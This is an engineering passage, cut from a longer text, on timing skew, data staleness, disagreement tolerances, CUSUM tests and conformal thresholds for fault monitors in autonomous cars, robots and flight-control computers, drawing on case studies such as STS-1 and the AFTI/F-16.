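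One process, which fetched commands sent from Mission Control, did not depend on this calculation. It ran on time, which put it one cycle ahead of everything else. This is execution skew, a difference in when two components reach the same point in their cycles. When engineers turned on the backup 20 minutes before launch, it took its schedule from the late processes. The command fetches appeared a cycle too soon and were missing at their scheduled time, so the backup stopped reading two of the four groups of critical data lines.

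The check caught a timing error that had been present for 30 hours without visible effect, but it did not show which component had caused it. Engineers first suspected the backup because the primary software seemed to be working perfectly. The process that looked early was actually the one running on time. The constant that had changed belonged to a routine with no apparent connection to the start time. Most simulations skipped the full start-up, and those that included it had a small chance of reproducing the fault. The fault had apparently occurred once in a laboratory about four months before the flight, but such a failure was easy to blame on the test equipment.

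Restarting the computers cleared the fault. Engineers knew by then that the timing would stay correct in flight if it was correct at the start, and the Shuttle launched two days late. An analyst found the full cause about eight hours after the launch. *STS-1 Failure to Sync*, Garman's later retrospective, describes the problem as otherwise benign, so the check delayed the launch over an error that would probably have done no harm. However, the backup could not distinguish this error from a dangerous one.

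### Matching messages from several sensors

A detector that combines camera images with lidar scans needs an image and a scan from about the same moment. The sensors run at different rates, so their stamps rarely coincide. A common solution, which Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, write out formally, is to choose for each image the scan with the nearest stamp and accept the pair if

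|t_camera − t_lidar| ≤ τ

where τ is a tolerance chosen by the engineers. For an image stamped 10.163 and scans stamped 10.100 and 10.200, the nearest scan is 37 milliseconds away. A tolerance of 50 milliseconds accepts the pair, and a tolerance of 20 milliseconds leaves the image without a partner.

ROS's *message_filters::sync::ApproximateTime* describes another method, which searches for the set of messages with the smallest gap between its earliest and latest timestamps. It uses each message only once. Because it doesn't need a tolerance, even the best available set may contain messages that are far apart in time, so a monitor should check the gap.

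Sensor rates limit how closely readings can be matched in time. *RocSync* (2025), a paper on synchronising cameras, gives the example of two cameras that each take 30 images a second. Their nearest images can be 16.7 milliseconds apart, and an object moving at 20 metres a second covers 33 centimetres in that time.

Inputs that match each other still need an age check. An image and a scan that are both 400 milliseconds old match perfectly, but a detector that combines them will place every moving object where it was 400 milliseconds ago.

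### When stamps match and contents do not

Data can be paired wrongly even when the timestamps are accurate, because a stamp gives one time for a measurement that may take much longer. A spinning lidar with ten turns a second takes 0.1 seconds per scan, and it measures the road ahead and the road behind at different moments. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a set of driving recordings from two cars whose sensors were synchronised to within 1 millisecond, tested the effect by projecting labelled objects from the lidar scans into the camera images and comparing them with hand-drawn boxes. When each scan was paired with the image that had the nearest stamp, 12% of the objects overlapped well with their hand-drawn boxes. The share rose to 25% when the pairing used the times at which the lidar had swept each camera's field of view, and to 28% when it used the times of the points on each object. These figures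 come from one recording in good conditions. The average distance between box centres fell only from 62 to 50 pixels, so the choice of matching method accounted for a small part of the total error.

Timestamps can also be wrong, as they were on the Ingenuity helicopter after it lost an image. A monitor that checks only timestamps will not detect this error. It also has to check the data itself, where moving objects can reveal the error because they appear in different places at different times.

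*Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) uses the share of an object's lidar points that fall inside the object's outline in the camera image to check synchronization. The researchers recorded passing road users with several delays between the lidars and three cameras. Although a common hardware signal triggered the sensors, the best delay was 30 milliseconds for one camera, 50 for another and 65 for the third, so a single correction for all three would have left errors.

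*MV2* (2026) compares images from cameras on two vehicles that had no common trigger. If the relative position of two cameras is known, a point in one image must lie on a particular line in the other, called the epipolar line. A moving object that lies far from its line suggests that the images come from different moments. Most errors in the recordings were small, which the researchers take as evidence that the cameras were synchronised. The test cannot detect a time difference from an object that moves along its line or from one that is stationary, such as a parked car, because both stay on the line.

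These checks were run on recordings, but Shahriar and colleagues built a detector that could in principle run in a car. It converts images and scans into the same kind of vector, computes their similarity over three consecutive messages from each sensor, and looks for patterns unlike those in correctly timed data. The researchers measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector gives a misaligned example a higher score than a correctly aligned one. On two sets of recordings, the AUC was 0.97 and 0.99 when the misalignment was constant, but 0.92 and 0.88 when it varied at random. At 0.88, the detector scores about one pair in eight in the wrong order, which would mean many false alarms or many missed faults in a car that runs the check several times a second. The researchers also trained the detector on correctly timed data from the same recordings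 they tested it on, and they warn that it may not work as well in unfamiliar conditions.

### What stale sensor data costs

Shahriar and colleagues measured the damage from late data by deliberately delaying camera or lidar data by a set number of frames. In KITTI, one of their two datasets, the lidar produces about ten frames a second, so a frame is roughly 100 milliseconds. A detector named MVXNet scored 84.1 out of 100 for cars on KITTI when both sensors were on time. When the lidar was one frame late, the detector's score fell to 9.7 for cars and from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians. Delaying the camera instead had almost no effect.

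A newer detector, BEVFusion, scored 88.8 for cars on the other set. Delaying the lidar by one frame reduced the score to 30.5, while delaying the camera by one frame reduced it by about 7%. When both sensors were one frame late, the score fell to 9.6 even though their inputs still matched each other, which is direct evidence that matching alone is not enough.

By contrast, a program that tracks cars over time relied more on the camera, and its accuracy fell by 73% when the camera data was three frames late. In a simulator, outdated lidar data with recent timestamps caused a car running Autoware to fail to detect an oncoming truck and hit it. In another run, it caused the car to brake for a vehicle that had already passed. The researchers did not test a physical car.

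Zoox's study concerns delays that arise in normal operation. Fan and colleagues define staleness as how much earlier the newest image received was captured than the image that should have arrived by now. Even an image with zero staleness has some age, because sending and processing it take time. In a 30-minute log from a busy scene, they found that the camera or the lidar was sometimes one frame late.

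They then trained a detector with some examples, equal to 1.25% of the original data, that had simulated delays of up to 100 milliseconds. The table compares its F1 scores, in percent, with those of the same detector trained without them.

| Camera data | Training | Cyclists | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Ordinary | 32.1 | 52.8 | 28.2 |
| On time | With stale examples | 30.8 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
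| 100 ms late | Ordinary | 14.1 | 36.6 | 6.3 |
| 100 ms late | With stale examples | 32.1 | 52.1 | 26.8 |
| Ignored | Ordinary | 30.9 | 52.9 | 30.1 |

The stale examples removed nearly all of the loss. Both detectors received the time difference between the camera and each lidar or radar point as an input, but the detector also needed stale examples to learn what the difference meant. Accuracy declined in both conditions when the share of stale examples approached 20%.

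Ignoring late camera images worked about as well as training the detector to handle them, and much better than giving them to the ordinary detector. This result may be specific to the camera. Such detectors usually depend most on the lidar, and ignoring it reduced accuracy much more than ignoring the camera did.

The two studies differ on which sensor matters more. Zoox's ordinary detector lost most of its ability to find pedestrians when camera data arrived late, while MVXNet's performance hardly changed. Engineers therefore have to measure the effect of each sensor's delay on their own model rather than copy an age limit from another.

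### Old context in a fast-slow controller

Fast-slow controllers use old data by design. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested such a controller in CARLA, a driving simulator that advances in ticks of 50 milliseconds. They started from LMDrive, an earlier driving agent built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. With 40 frames of history, LMDrive takes about 89 milliseconds per decision, so it runs only on every second tick and repeats its last command on the ticks between.

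The new controller keeps the large model and adds a small one with 337 million parameters. The large model stores its intermediate results about the instruction and the scene in a cache, and adds one new frame to the cache every four ticks. On every tick, the small model reads the cache and the current camera image and outputs a path. The cache is up to date on the tick when a frame is added, then one, two and three ticks old before the next frame.

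To prepare the small model for this, Li and colleagues hid a random number of the most recent cached frames in each training example. The small model had to learn to combine an outdated summary of the scene with a current image.

They compared three versions on 32 short routes. The middle column shows the new controller when it, too, produced a command only every second tick (10 times a second). Dashes mark comparisons they did not make.

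| | LMDrive, 10 Hz | New controller, 10 Hz | New controller, 20 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Route completed (%) | 37.0 | 82.1 | 94.0 |
| Driving score | 28.8 | 34.0 | 32.9 |
| Route deviations per km | 25.0 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Red-light violations per km | – | 10.4 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle collisions per km | 3.2 | – | 11.2 |

Route completion rose from 37.0% to 82.1% with the new small model. Fresh commands on every tick raised it to 94.0% and reduced red-light violations by a third. The driving score, which includes penalties for violations and collisions, did not improve with fresher commands. The difference between 34.0 and 32.9 is within the variation between runs, and even the larger differences are uncertain because each version was run only once or twice.

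The new controller collided with other vehicles 11.2 times per kilometre, compared with 3.2 for LMDrive. Li and colleagues conclude that the increase is only partly explained by the car completing more of its route and so meeting more traffic, and that the small model had not learned to handle that traffic safely. They do not give the new controller's collision rate at 10 Hz, so it is unclear whether fresher commands or the new model caused the increase. They also state that the study provides no evidence that the controller is ready for real roads.

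The study provides limited evidence about the effect of the cache's age, because both versions of the new controller read an ageing cache and the comparison tests the age of the commands. Training with hidden frames reduced the error in the predicted path from 0.037 to 0.031 metres, but Li and colleagues measured this with an up-to-date cache. How quickly the driving would deteriorate with a cache four or ten ticks old remains unknown.

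The simulator also paused while the controller computed. The models needed 32 milliseconds per tick, but the complete step, including formatting the sensor data, took a median of 58 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds available. On a real road, the world would have kept moving. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested robots that navigate among pedestrians, with and without such pauses. Every method did worse when the pedestrians kept moving during the computation, so results from a simulator that pauses probably understate how much old data worsens performance.

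### Setting the age limit

A monitor should measure the age of data in seconds rather than ticks, because ticks can vary in length. Three 50-millisecond ticks last 150 milliseconds, in which a car travels 3 metres at 20 metres a second, or 75 centimetres at 5 metres a second. If each tick took 58 milliseconds, three ticks would last 174 milliseconds and the faster car would travel about 3.5 metres. A monitor that counted ticks would report an age of three for either tick length.

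Because the same age can be harmless at low speed and dangerous at high speed, the limit should depend on speed. It should also depend on the ages in the model's training data, since nobody knows how the model behaves on older data until they test it. Both conditions fit in one formula:

limit = min(d / v, A)

Here d is the distance that objects may move before the data becomes misleading, v is the speed at which the car and other objects may approach each other, and A is the greatest age covered by training and tests. Suppose d is 2 metres and A is 150 milliseconds. At 20 metres a second, the first term is 100 milliseconds, so a cache three ticks old is too old. Engineers would have to refresh it every three ticks or slow the car down. At 5 metres a second, the first term is 400 milliseconds, so the 150-millisecond limit from training and tests applies instead.

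The car's own speed is not always the right value for v. Two cars approaching each other, each at 20 metres a second, close the gap between them by 6 metres in 150 milliseconds, and a cyclist may ride towards a stationary car.

The value of d depends on what a component uses from the data. The small model in Li and colleagues' controller receives the current image on every tick and may need the cache mainly for an instruction such as "turn left at the next junction", for which 3 metres seldom matter. But it may also use a pedestrian's position from the cache, and engineers cannot tell whether it does by inspecting the stored numbers. If they cannot find out by testing either, they should choose d as if the component did rely on old positions.

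### Why a tolerant system still needs an age check

Training on stale data and checking for stale data solve different problems. Training reduces the errors that ordinary delays cause and lets the machine continue without interruption. It does not protect against data ages that the training did not cover, or signal when they occur.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, derive the training range from the largest gap measured between the inputs of the large and small models on the running robot. They divide this gap by the time between frames in the training data and round up, so a gap of 230 milliseconds with frames every 50 milliseconds would give five frames. Their humanoid robot succeeded in 23 of 24 pick-and-place trials, compared with 16 of 24 for a version that waited for the large model.

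However, the gap can exceed the largest that engineers have measured. Yano and Azumi point out that execution times in driving software vary with the number of objects in the scene and with other programs running on the same processor, and that engineers cannot rule out rare missed deadlines. The delay may grow on a crowded street, where old data is most dangerous.

The small model in DASH has no input for the age of the large model's output. It always reads the newest output, which avoids a backlog, but that output can still be old. If the large model stopped, the small one could keep reading the same output and producing commands 20 times a second, and a monitor that checked only the command rate would not detect the fault. A monitor that also calculated the output's age, by subtracting its timestamp from the current time, would detect the fault as soon as the age passed the limit.

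Frequent updates can also make data look fresher than it is. Hu and colleagues pass partial results from their large model to the planner while that model is still computing, which shortens the time per update from 0.788 to 0.185 seconds. All the partial results from one computation are based on the images it started with, so they should carry the timestamps of those images rather than the times of the updates.

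*CauSyncVLA* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot controller that tolerates old data up to an age limit. The controller stores the capture time with each output of its large vision model. When a fast component needs the output, a small network uses the robot's movements since that time to estimate what the large model would produce now. If the output is older than the longest history the small network accepts, the controller waits for a new one.

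On 320 recorded sequences, using the old output unchanged gave an average squared error of 0.104 in the resulting actions. A correction based only on age reduced the error to 0.072, and one based on the full record of movements reduced it to 0.010. The record contains only the robot's own states and commands, so it cannot show that somebody has moved a cup in the meantime.

When data arrives at a regular rate, engineers can set the limit to separate a normal delay from a missed update. Fan and colleagues suggest using data from a late sensor up to a threshold such as 150 milliseconds and ignoring it beyond that. Their cameras take an image every 100 milliseconds, so this threshold allows one missing image but not two. In Li and colleagues' controller, the cache is never more than three ticks old in normal operation, so an age of four ticks would mean a refresh had failed. If the ticks do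 last 50 milliseconds, a limit of 175 milliseconds would catch the first failure.

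## Setting the tolerance for disagreement

Two healthy components seldom give exactly the same value for the same quantity, even when both use fresh data. Their sensors are noisy, they read their inputs at slightly different moments, and trained components make errors. A monitor that compares them needs a tolerance window, which sets how far two signals may differ, and for how long, before the monitor declares a fault. *Experience With Synchronous and Asynchronous Digital Control Systems* (Regenie, Chacon and Lock, 1986) defines the window this way for aircraft flight-control computers.

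### Size and duration

Suppose a car's tracker and planner each store a position for a cyclist, and the check raises an alarm only when the two positions differ by more than 0.7 metres for longer than 0.2 seconds. A difference of 0.9 metres that lasts for 0.3 seconds raises an alarm, but a single reading of 0.9 metres does not.

If the permitted difference is too small, ordinary noise and timing differences raise false alarms. If it is too large, the monitor misses some real errors and catches others only after they have grown. Van Vliet (1984), in *Flight Testing a Digital Flight Control System*, adds that an aircraft may then lurch when a healthy computer takes over, because the faulty command has already moved far from the correct one.

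There is a similar tradeoff in how long a disagreement may last before it raises an alarm. If the limit is too short, one noisy reading or late message can trigger the alarm, while too long a limit lets the machine act on the wrong value until the alarm is raised.

The way the monitor counts readings also affects which faults it catches. A rule that requires seven consecutive readings over the limit will miss a fault that drops below the limit on every seventh reading, even though six readings in seven are wrong. *Fault Detection and Isolation Strategy for Redundant Inertial Measurement Units* (Zanetti, Alaniz and colleagues, 2014) describes a monitor for the motion sensors of crewed aircraft and spacecraft that avoids this problem by counting how many of the last N readings exceeded the limit. A moderate count puts the sensor on probation, and a higher count marks it as failed. With N =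 20, engineers might set these thresholds at 5 and 10.

The counter itself can go wrong. HiMAT, a remotely piloted NASA research aircraft, had a program that counted how long a radio fault had lasted. The program declared a failure when the count reached a set value, but it kept counting. Eventually the counter exceeded its maximum and restarted from its lowest value, which cancelled the failure until the count reached the set value again. A permanent fault therefore looked intermittent. Engineers found the error in ground tests and corrected the software. They also found in flight that some brief failures cleared before the engineer on duty could see them, so they added a latch that kept each failure on the display.

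### The AFTI/F-16 flight tests

The AFTI/F-16 was a modified fighter that the US Air Force, NASA and the US Navy flew 118 times between July 1982 and July 1983. It was unstable in pitch and needed computer control throughout each flight. Its software had no trained components, but its engineers, like the builders of a learned controller, had to decide how much healthy computers could disagree.

Three computers ran identical programs without synchronising their cycles. Each cycle took about 16 milliseconds, and two computers could be up to about 8 milliseconds apart, a difference called execution skew. The designers accepted the skew because they expected independent computers to tolerate faults and electromagnetic interference better.

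The computers compared values at two points in each cycle. At the input, each computer read three copies of a sensor, checked that they agreed to within 15% of full scale, and used their average. It then calculated commands for the aircraft's control surfaces, such as the elevator and the flaps. At the output, each computer compared the commands from all three computers. If one command differed by more than 15% of the surface's full movement for seven cycles, or about 112 milliseconds, the computers stopped using it. Several rejected commands from the same computer counted as a failure of that computer.

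Regenie and colleagues report nine failures of the flight control system in 177.2 flight hours. Each one interrupted the mission or forced the pilot to land. Seven happened because the computers switched submodes at different times. A submode is a variant of the control program that the software selects automatically within a flight mode. When one computer switched before another, their commands could differ by more than the tolerance, and the monitor treated a healthy computer as faulty. The other two failures were brief, and engineers could not reproduce them.

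Other accounts of the same tests give different counts. Mackall (1983), in *AFTI/F-16 Digital Flight Control System Experience*, lists 15 false failures, three unexplained failures and one real failure, which engineers traced to a displaced pin in the wiring. Van Vliet counts 41 fault indications, some of which left the aircraft flying on one of its three computers. Pilots could reset the system in almost every case, and none of the faults changed how the aircraft handled. By Mackall's count, though, at least 15 of the 19 failures were false, and a false failure removes a healthy computer that the pilot may need if a real failure follows.

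Submode switches are hard to cover with a tolerance because they make the output jump. Suppose a submode begins when an angle passes 10 degrees, and one computer has an average reading of 9.9 degrees while another has 10.1. The two run different control programs for as long as the angle stays near 10, which may be much longer than seven cycles, and the difference between their outputs depends little on the 0.2 degrees between their inputs. A trained detector's output can jump in the same way when its score for "cyclist" stays near the threshold for that class. Engineers can compare the submodes or classes directly, with a deadline like the one in the mode-change rule, instead of widening the tolerance.

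The lack of synchronisation between the AFTI/F-16's computers was only part of the cause of its problems. Another NASA test aircraft, the F-8, had an experimental backup system whose three computers were also unsynchronised. They ran simple control programs and exchanged no data, and the system had no faults in ground or flight tests. Regenie and colleagues conclude that complexity mattered more than synchronisation. The F-8's main computers, which were synchronised, usually stayed within 10 microseconds of each other and had no false failures apart from hardware problems.

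### High gains and rate-dependent tolerances

Before the AFTI/F-16's first flight, its computers were already rejecting each other's commands during fast manoeuvres. This happened because the computers read the sensors at different moments (skew), so their averages differed slightly whenever the sensor values were changing. The control programs then multiplied the difference by a factor called the gain. The designers had used an optimisation method that, according to Van Vliet, made some gains many times larger than the equivalent gains in an ordinary F-16.

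An invented example shows the size of the effect. An input changes by 50 units a second, and one component reads it 16 milliseconds after another. Their inputs differ by 50 × 0.016 = 0.8. If both components have a gain of 5, their outputs differ by 4, although neither has a fault. A fixed tolerance of 3 would raise a false alarm. Engineers could instead use a tolerance that grows with the rate of change:

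tolerance = 1 + gain × rate × skew

The constant term of 1 allows for noise. During the manoeuvre the tolerance is 1 + 5 × 50 × 0.016 = 5, so the harmless difference of 4 passes. When the input is steady, the tolerance returns to 1. The table compares the two rules, each of which raises an alarm when the difference exceeds its tolerance.

| Situation | Output difference | Fixed tolerance of 3 | Rate-dependent tolerance |
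|---|---|---|---|
| Steady input, no fault | 0 | No alarm | No alarm (limit 1) |
| Steady input, real error of 3 | 3 | Missed | Alarm (limit 1) |
| Manoeuvre, no fault, full skew | 4 | False alarm | No alarm (limit 5) |
| Manoeuvre, real error of 3, no skew at that moment | 3 | Missed | Missed (limit 5) |

The last row shows the drawback of the wider tolerance. The monitor misses an error of 3 during the manoeuvre unless skew adds more than 2 in the same direction. Skew in the opposite direction cancels part of the error. In the worst case, noise and skew together cancel 5 units of error, so the monitor is certain to detect only errors above 10. The monitor will catch an error that lasts until the input is steady again, but a car may have finished its swerve by then.

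Engineers on the AFTI/F-16 similarly let the 15% limit on each command rise to as much as 30%, depending on how fast the command was changing. Van Vliet argues that this kept the same protection against real failures. A faulty computer whose command changed rapidly would widen its own limit, but the other two computers would still apply 15% and reject the command.

That argument holds only if at least two healthy computers make their own comparisons. If a single monitor compares two components and calculates the rate from the faulty one's output, the fault widens the tolerance meant to detect it. Zanetti and colleagues calculate the expected error from whichever sensor reading is closest to the average. They reason that if only one sensor fails at a time, its reading will be an outlier and will not affect the calculation.

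Even with the wider limit, the monitor again rejected healthy outputs when engineers fired the aircraft's gun on the ground. Vibration from the gun disturbed the measured sideways acceleration and yaw rate (the speed at which the nose turns left or right), and the high gains magnified these disturbances. Engineers also sampled some inputs more often and had to reduce the gains, which slowed the aircraft's response in pitch. Pilots still gave its handling the top rating in all combat modes.

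Accurate time stamps can also keep the tolerance small. If they record when each component read its input, the monitor can estimate what both outputs would have been at the same moment. If this reduces the timing uncertainty from 16 milliseconds to 2, the tolerance in the example falls from 5 to 1 + 5 × 50 × 0.002 = 1.5, and an error of 3 would exceed it during the manoeuvre as well.

The gain of a trained component is harder to determine because nobody chose it and it varies with the input. Engineers can estimate it by running the component on pairs of inputs recorded 16 milliseconds apart and measuring how much the outputs differ. If a few pairs produce very large differences, a tolerance wide enough for every pair may hide most real errors.

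Tolerances at different points in the controller also have to be consistent with each other. If an input check allows a difference of 0.5 and the next component has a gain of 5, that component's output may differ by 2.5 even when it is working correctly. An output check with a tolerance of 2 would then wrongly report a fault in that component. Tests of the AFTI/F-16 revealed a fault of this general kind, in which a constant error in the airspeed and altitude data could make whole computers fail even though it was too small to exceed the 15% limit.

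### Adding up error sources

Zanetti and colleagues calculate their tolerance from known sources of error, such as sensor noise, constant offsets, misalignment and timing differences. For each source they estimate a standard deviation, the typical size of a random error. For timing, they multiply the standard deviation of the timing error by the rate of change, so their tolerance also grows when the vehicle manoeuvres.

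Independent errors rarely all reach their largest values together, so Zanetti and colleagues add the squares of the standard deviations and take the root. Suppose the input again changes by 50 units a second, the timing error has a standard deviation of 4 milliseconds, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15. Timing contributes 50 × 0.004 = 0.2, and the total is

√(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25

If two components estimate the same quantity with typical errors of 0.15 and 0.20, the typical difference between their estimates is 0.25, the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Adding the two errors directly would give 0.35. Engineers multiply the 0.25 by a factor that sets the balance between false alarms and missed faults, so a factor of 3 would give a tolerance of 0.75. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Two trained components that read the same blurred image may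 make related errors, which can either widen or narrow the normal difference between them.

### CUSUM: adding up small disagreements

A fault may cause a lasting difference that stays below the tolerance, for example when a detector starts to place every object 20 centimetres too far to the left. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, detects such faults by adding up evidence over many readings.

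Let x be the disagreement at each reading, μ its average when the components are healthy, and δ a small allowance called the slack. The sum S starts at zero, and each new reading updates it:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − δ)

The monitor raises an alarm when the sum S reaches a threshold h. S increases with each reading above μ + δ and decreases with each reading below it, but never falls below zero, so a long healthy period can't lower it enough to hide a later fault. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which applies the test to groups of AI agents, also resets S to zero after each alarm.

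In the following run, the average healthy disagreement is 0.2 metres, the slack is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.8. A fault begins at the fourth reading.

| Reading | Disagreement x | x − 0.3 | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8, alarm |

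No reading exceeds 0.7 metres, so a fixed tolerance of that size would never raise an alarm. CUSUM raises one on the fifth reading after the fault begins. After the fault, x averages 0.46, which adds 0.16 to the sum per reading, so the sum reaches the threshold of 0.8 in 0.8 / 0.16 = 5 readings.

This version detects only an increase. If x can be positive or negative, such as an error to the left or right, engineers need a second sum to detect decreases. They often set the slack to half the smallest shift they want to detect. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays true alarms.

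Two quantities describe this trade-off. *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025) defines the average run length as the average number of readings before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the expected detection delay as the average number of readings between a change and the alarm. At 20 readings a second, an average run length of 100,000 readings means a false alarm about every 83 minutes. *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025) recounts Gary Lorden's proof that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given limit on false alarms. The proof assumes that successive readings are independent, but successive camera images are not, because a difficult scene may cause a large disagreement in every image for several seconds. Engineers should therefore measure the time between false alarms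 on recorded runs instead of relying on the formula for independent readings.

CUSUM can also miss a fault that disappears too soon. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) analyses classifiers that keep learning while they operate. When the data changes, such a classifier makes more errors until it adapts. With the slack of 0.1 from the example, a shift of 0.2 adds an average of 0.1 to the sum per reading. If the classifier adapts after five readings, the sum reaches only about 0.5 and then declines. An alarm may also come after the classifier has begun to adapt, when its error rate is already falling.

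Zanetti and colleagues run one test on heavily smoothed data to detect small lasting errors, and another on lightly smoothed data to detect sudden faults sooner. Heavy smoothing cancels most of the noise but leaves a constant error unchanged. For example, averaging 100 independent readings reduces the standard deviation of the noise to a tenth.

### Split conformal prediction

Some disagreements have no natural units. A consistency score is a number that says how strongly two outputs disagree, with higher values for more disagreement. If it comes from comparing learned vectors or action chunks, engineers can't derive a tolerance from speed and skew. They can instead compute a threshold from a calibration set of recorded runs. The standard method is split conformal prediction:

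1. Collect n successful runs that played no part in training the components or the score.
2. Reduce each run to one number, usually its largest consistency score.
3. Sort the n numbers and choose the largest acceptable share of false alarms, α.
4. Use the k-th smallest number as the threshold, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) calibrates a robot monitor on 50 successful simulated runs with a false-alarm target of 5%. Here k is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, rounded up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th smallest of the 50 numbers. If the three largest were 3.1, 3.4 and 5.2, the threshold would be 3.4.

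We don't have to know how the scores are distributed to follow the reasoning. We assume that a new successful run, added to the 50, is equally likely to have any rank among the 51. Its score exceeds the 49th smallest calibration score only if it ranks 50th or 51st, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. If the threshold were the 48th smallest score, the probability would be 3/51, or 5.9%, which is above the target.

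Some monitors omit the correction that turns n into n + 1. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector for robots, omits it and calls its false-alarm level approximate. The correction matters most for small calibration sets. With 10 runs and a target of 5%, the corrected formula requires the 11th smallest of 10 numbers, which does not exist. Using the largest of the 10 as the threshold guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most 1/11, or about 9%. Engineers need at least 19 runs for a 5% target. Agia had only 10 for a real robot that pushed a chair, so the 5% guarantee could not apply. The monitor raised one false alarm in 10 successful test runs.

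Treating each run as one number avoids counting 50 runs of 1,000 readings as 50,000 independent examples, since readings within a run depend on each other. The 5% false-alarm rate then applies to whole runs. If a car makes 20 trips a day and each counts as a run, that rate means one false alarm a day on average. If four monitors each have a 5% rate, up to 20% of runs may contain a false alarm. To keep the total at most 5%, engineers could set each monitor to 1.25%, which requires at least 79 calibration runs.

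### Exchangeability and what the guarantee averages over

The argument about ranks depends on exchangeability. The calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable if reordering them would not change the joint distribution of their scores. Independent runs from the same conditions are exchangeable. If all 50 calibration runs took place in sunshine, a new run on a rainy day is not exchangeable with them.

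*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates a detector for two-armed robots in a similar way and warns that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the surroundings break the assumption. Retraining a component can break it too.

Agia's tests show how badly a threshold can fail in new conditions. While two simulated robots closed a box, one monitor used an image network to measure how much the current images differed from those in the calibration runs. Under familiar conditions, it raised false alarms in 5% of successful runs, as intended. Agia then changed the box's size and shape beyond what the robots had seen in training. The robots still succeeded in 41% of runs, but the monitor raised an alarm in every successful run. Agia's own monitor, which measures how much successive action chunks disagree, raised false alarms in only 7% of them.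 Both monitors used the same calibration method, so the difference came from their scores.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies thresholds from familiar robot tasks to new ones because no calibration data exists yet for the new tasks. The scores of successful runs looked similar on both kinds of task. This similarity supports reusing the thresholds, but it may not hold for other new tasks.

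Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that any one set may give a higher or lower rate. A team that happens to record 50 unusually smooth runs gets a low threshold and too many false alarms. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) and *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) both derive the distribution of this rate. For independent runs with continuous scores, the share of new successful runs that stay below the threshold follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, which is Beta(49, 2) here.

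This distribution has an average of 49/51, which matches the average false-alarm rate of 3.9%. It implies a 28% chance that the threshold from a particular set of 50 runs has an actual false-alarm rate above 5%, and a 3% chance of a rate above 10%. With 1,000 runs, the rate would usually lie between about 3.6% and 6.4%. Using more runs or a stricter target would give engineers more confidence in the one threshold they install.

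The guarantee does not cover missed failures. A monitor that never raised an alarm would also meet a 5% limit on false alarms. Agia's action-chunk monitor detected 99% of failures in the box task when the robots behaved erratically. In a task where robots had to cover an object, it detected only 12% of failures, because the robots usually failed in a steady, consistent way. Its false-alarm rates in the two tasks were similar, at 6% and 7%. Agia notes that no method can guarantee detection without examples of failures or assumptions about what failures look like.

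### Engineering tolerances and calibrated thresholds

Engineers calculate an engineering tolerance from known quantities, such as gain, rate and skew, so they can set one for a manoeuvre nobody has recorded. If it raises a false alarm, they can check which quantity they estimated wrongly. However, the tolerance covers only the effects they included. Engineers on the AFTI/F-16 initially used skew to set the tolerances but did not search for the worst skew in each mode and flight condition, because there were too many combinations. Mackall reports that later tests at the supposed worst case improved the results but still missed some faults.

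A calibrated threshold includes every effect in the recorded runs, even those nobody understood, so it can hide faults. If changes in an object's classification like those before the Tempe crash happened on many uneventful trips, a threshold calibrated on those trips would treat them as normal. An engineering tolerance based on what the planner needs, such as the 1-metre limit on the predictor's error, could expose such a fault the first time it occurred.

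A single calibrated threshold can also cause the monitor to miss errors when the input is steady. In the invented example with a gain of 5, suppose that almost every calibration run contains a fast manoeuvre with a harmless difference of 4. The largest score in each of those runs will be about 4, and so will the threshold. The monitor would then miss an error of 3 even when the input was steady. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls thresholds based on each run's largest score simple but conservative, and also tests thresholds that vary with time.

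*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* describes one way to construct such a threshold, using the average score of successful runs at each moment and the typical spread around that average. Calibration then determines what multiple of the spread to add to the average. This works for a robot that repeats a task, because the tenth second of one run resembles the tenth second of another, but not for a car in traffic, which may be stopped at a light ten seconds into one trip and turning sharply ten seconds into the next.

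For a car, engineers can combine the two approaches. They divide each disagreement by its rate-dependent tolerance and calibrate a threshold for the ratio. In the example, the harmless difference of 4 during the manoeuvre becomes 4/5 = 0.8, and an error of 3 with a steady input becomes 3/1 = 3. If calibration gives a threshold of 0.9, the monitor accepts the manoeuvre and detects the error. The formula accounts for speed and skew, and the data corrects its estimates where they were too cautious or too optimistic. An error of 3 during the manoeuvre can still go undetected, since its ratio may be only 0.6. Engineers can make that error detectable by reducing the skew, but not by calibrating the threshold.

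## Comparing components and finding the one at fault

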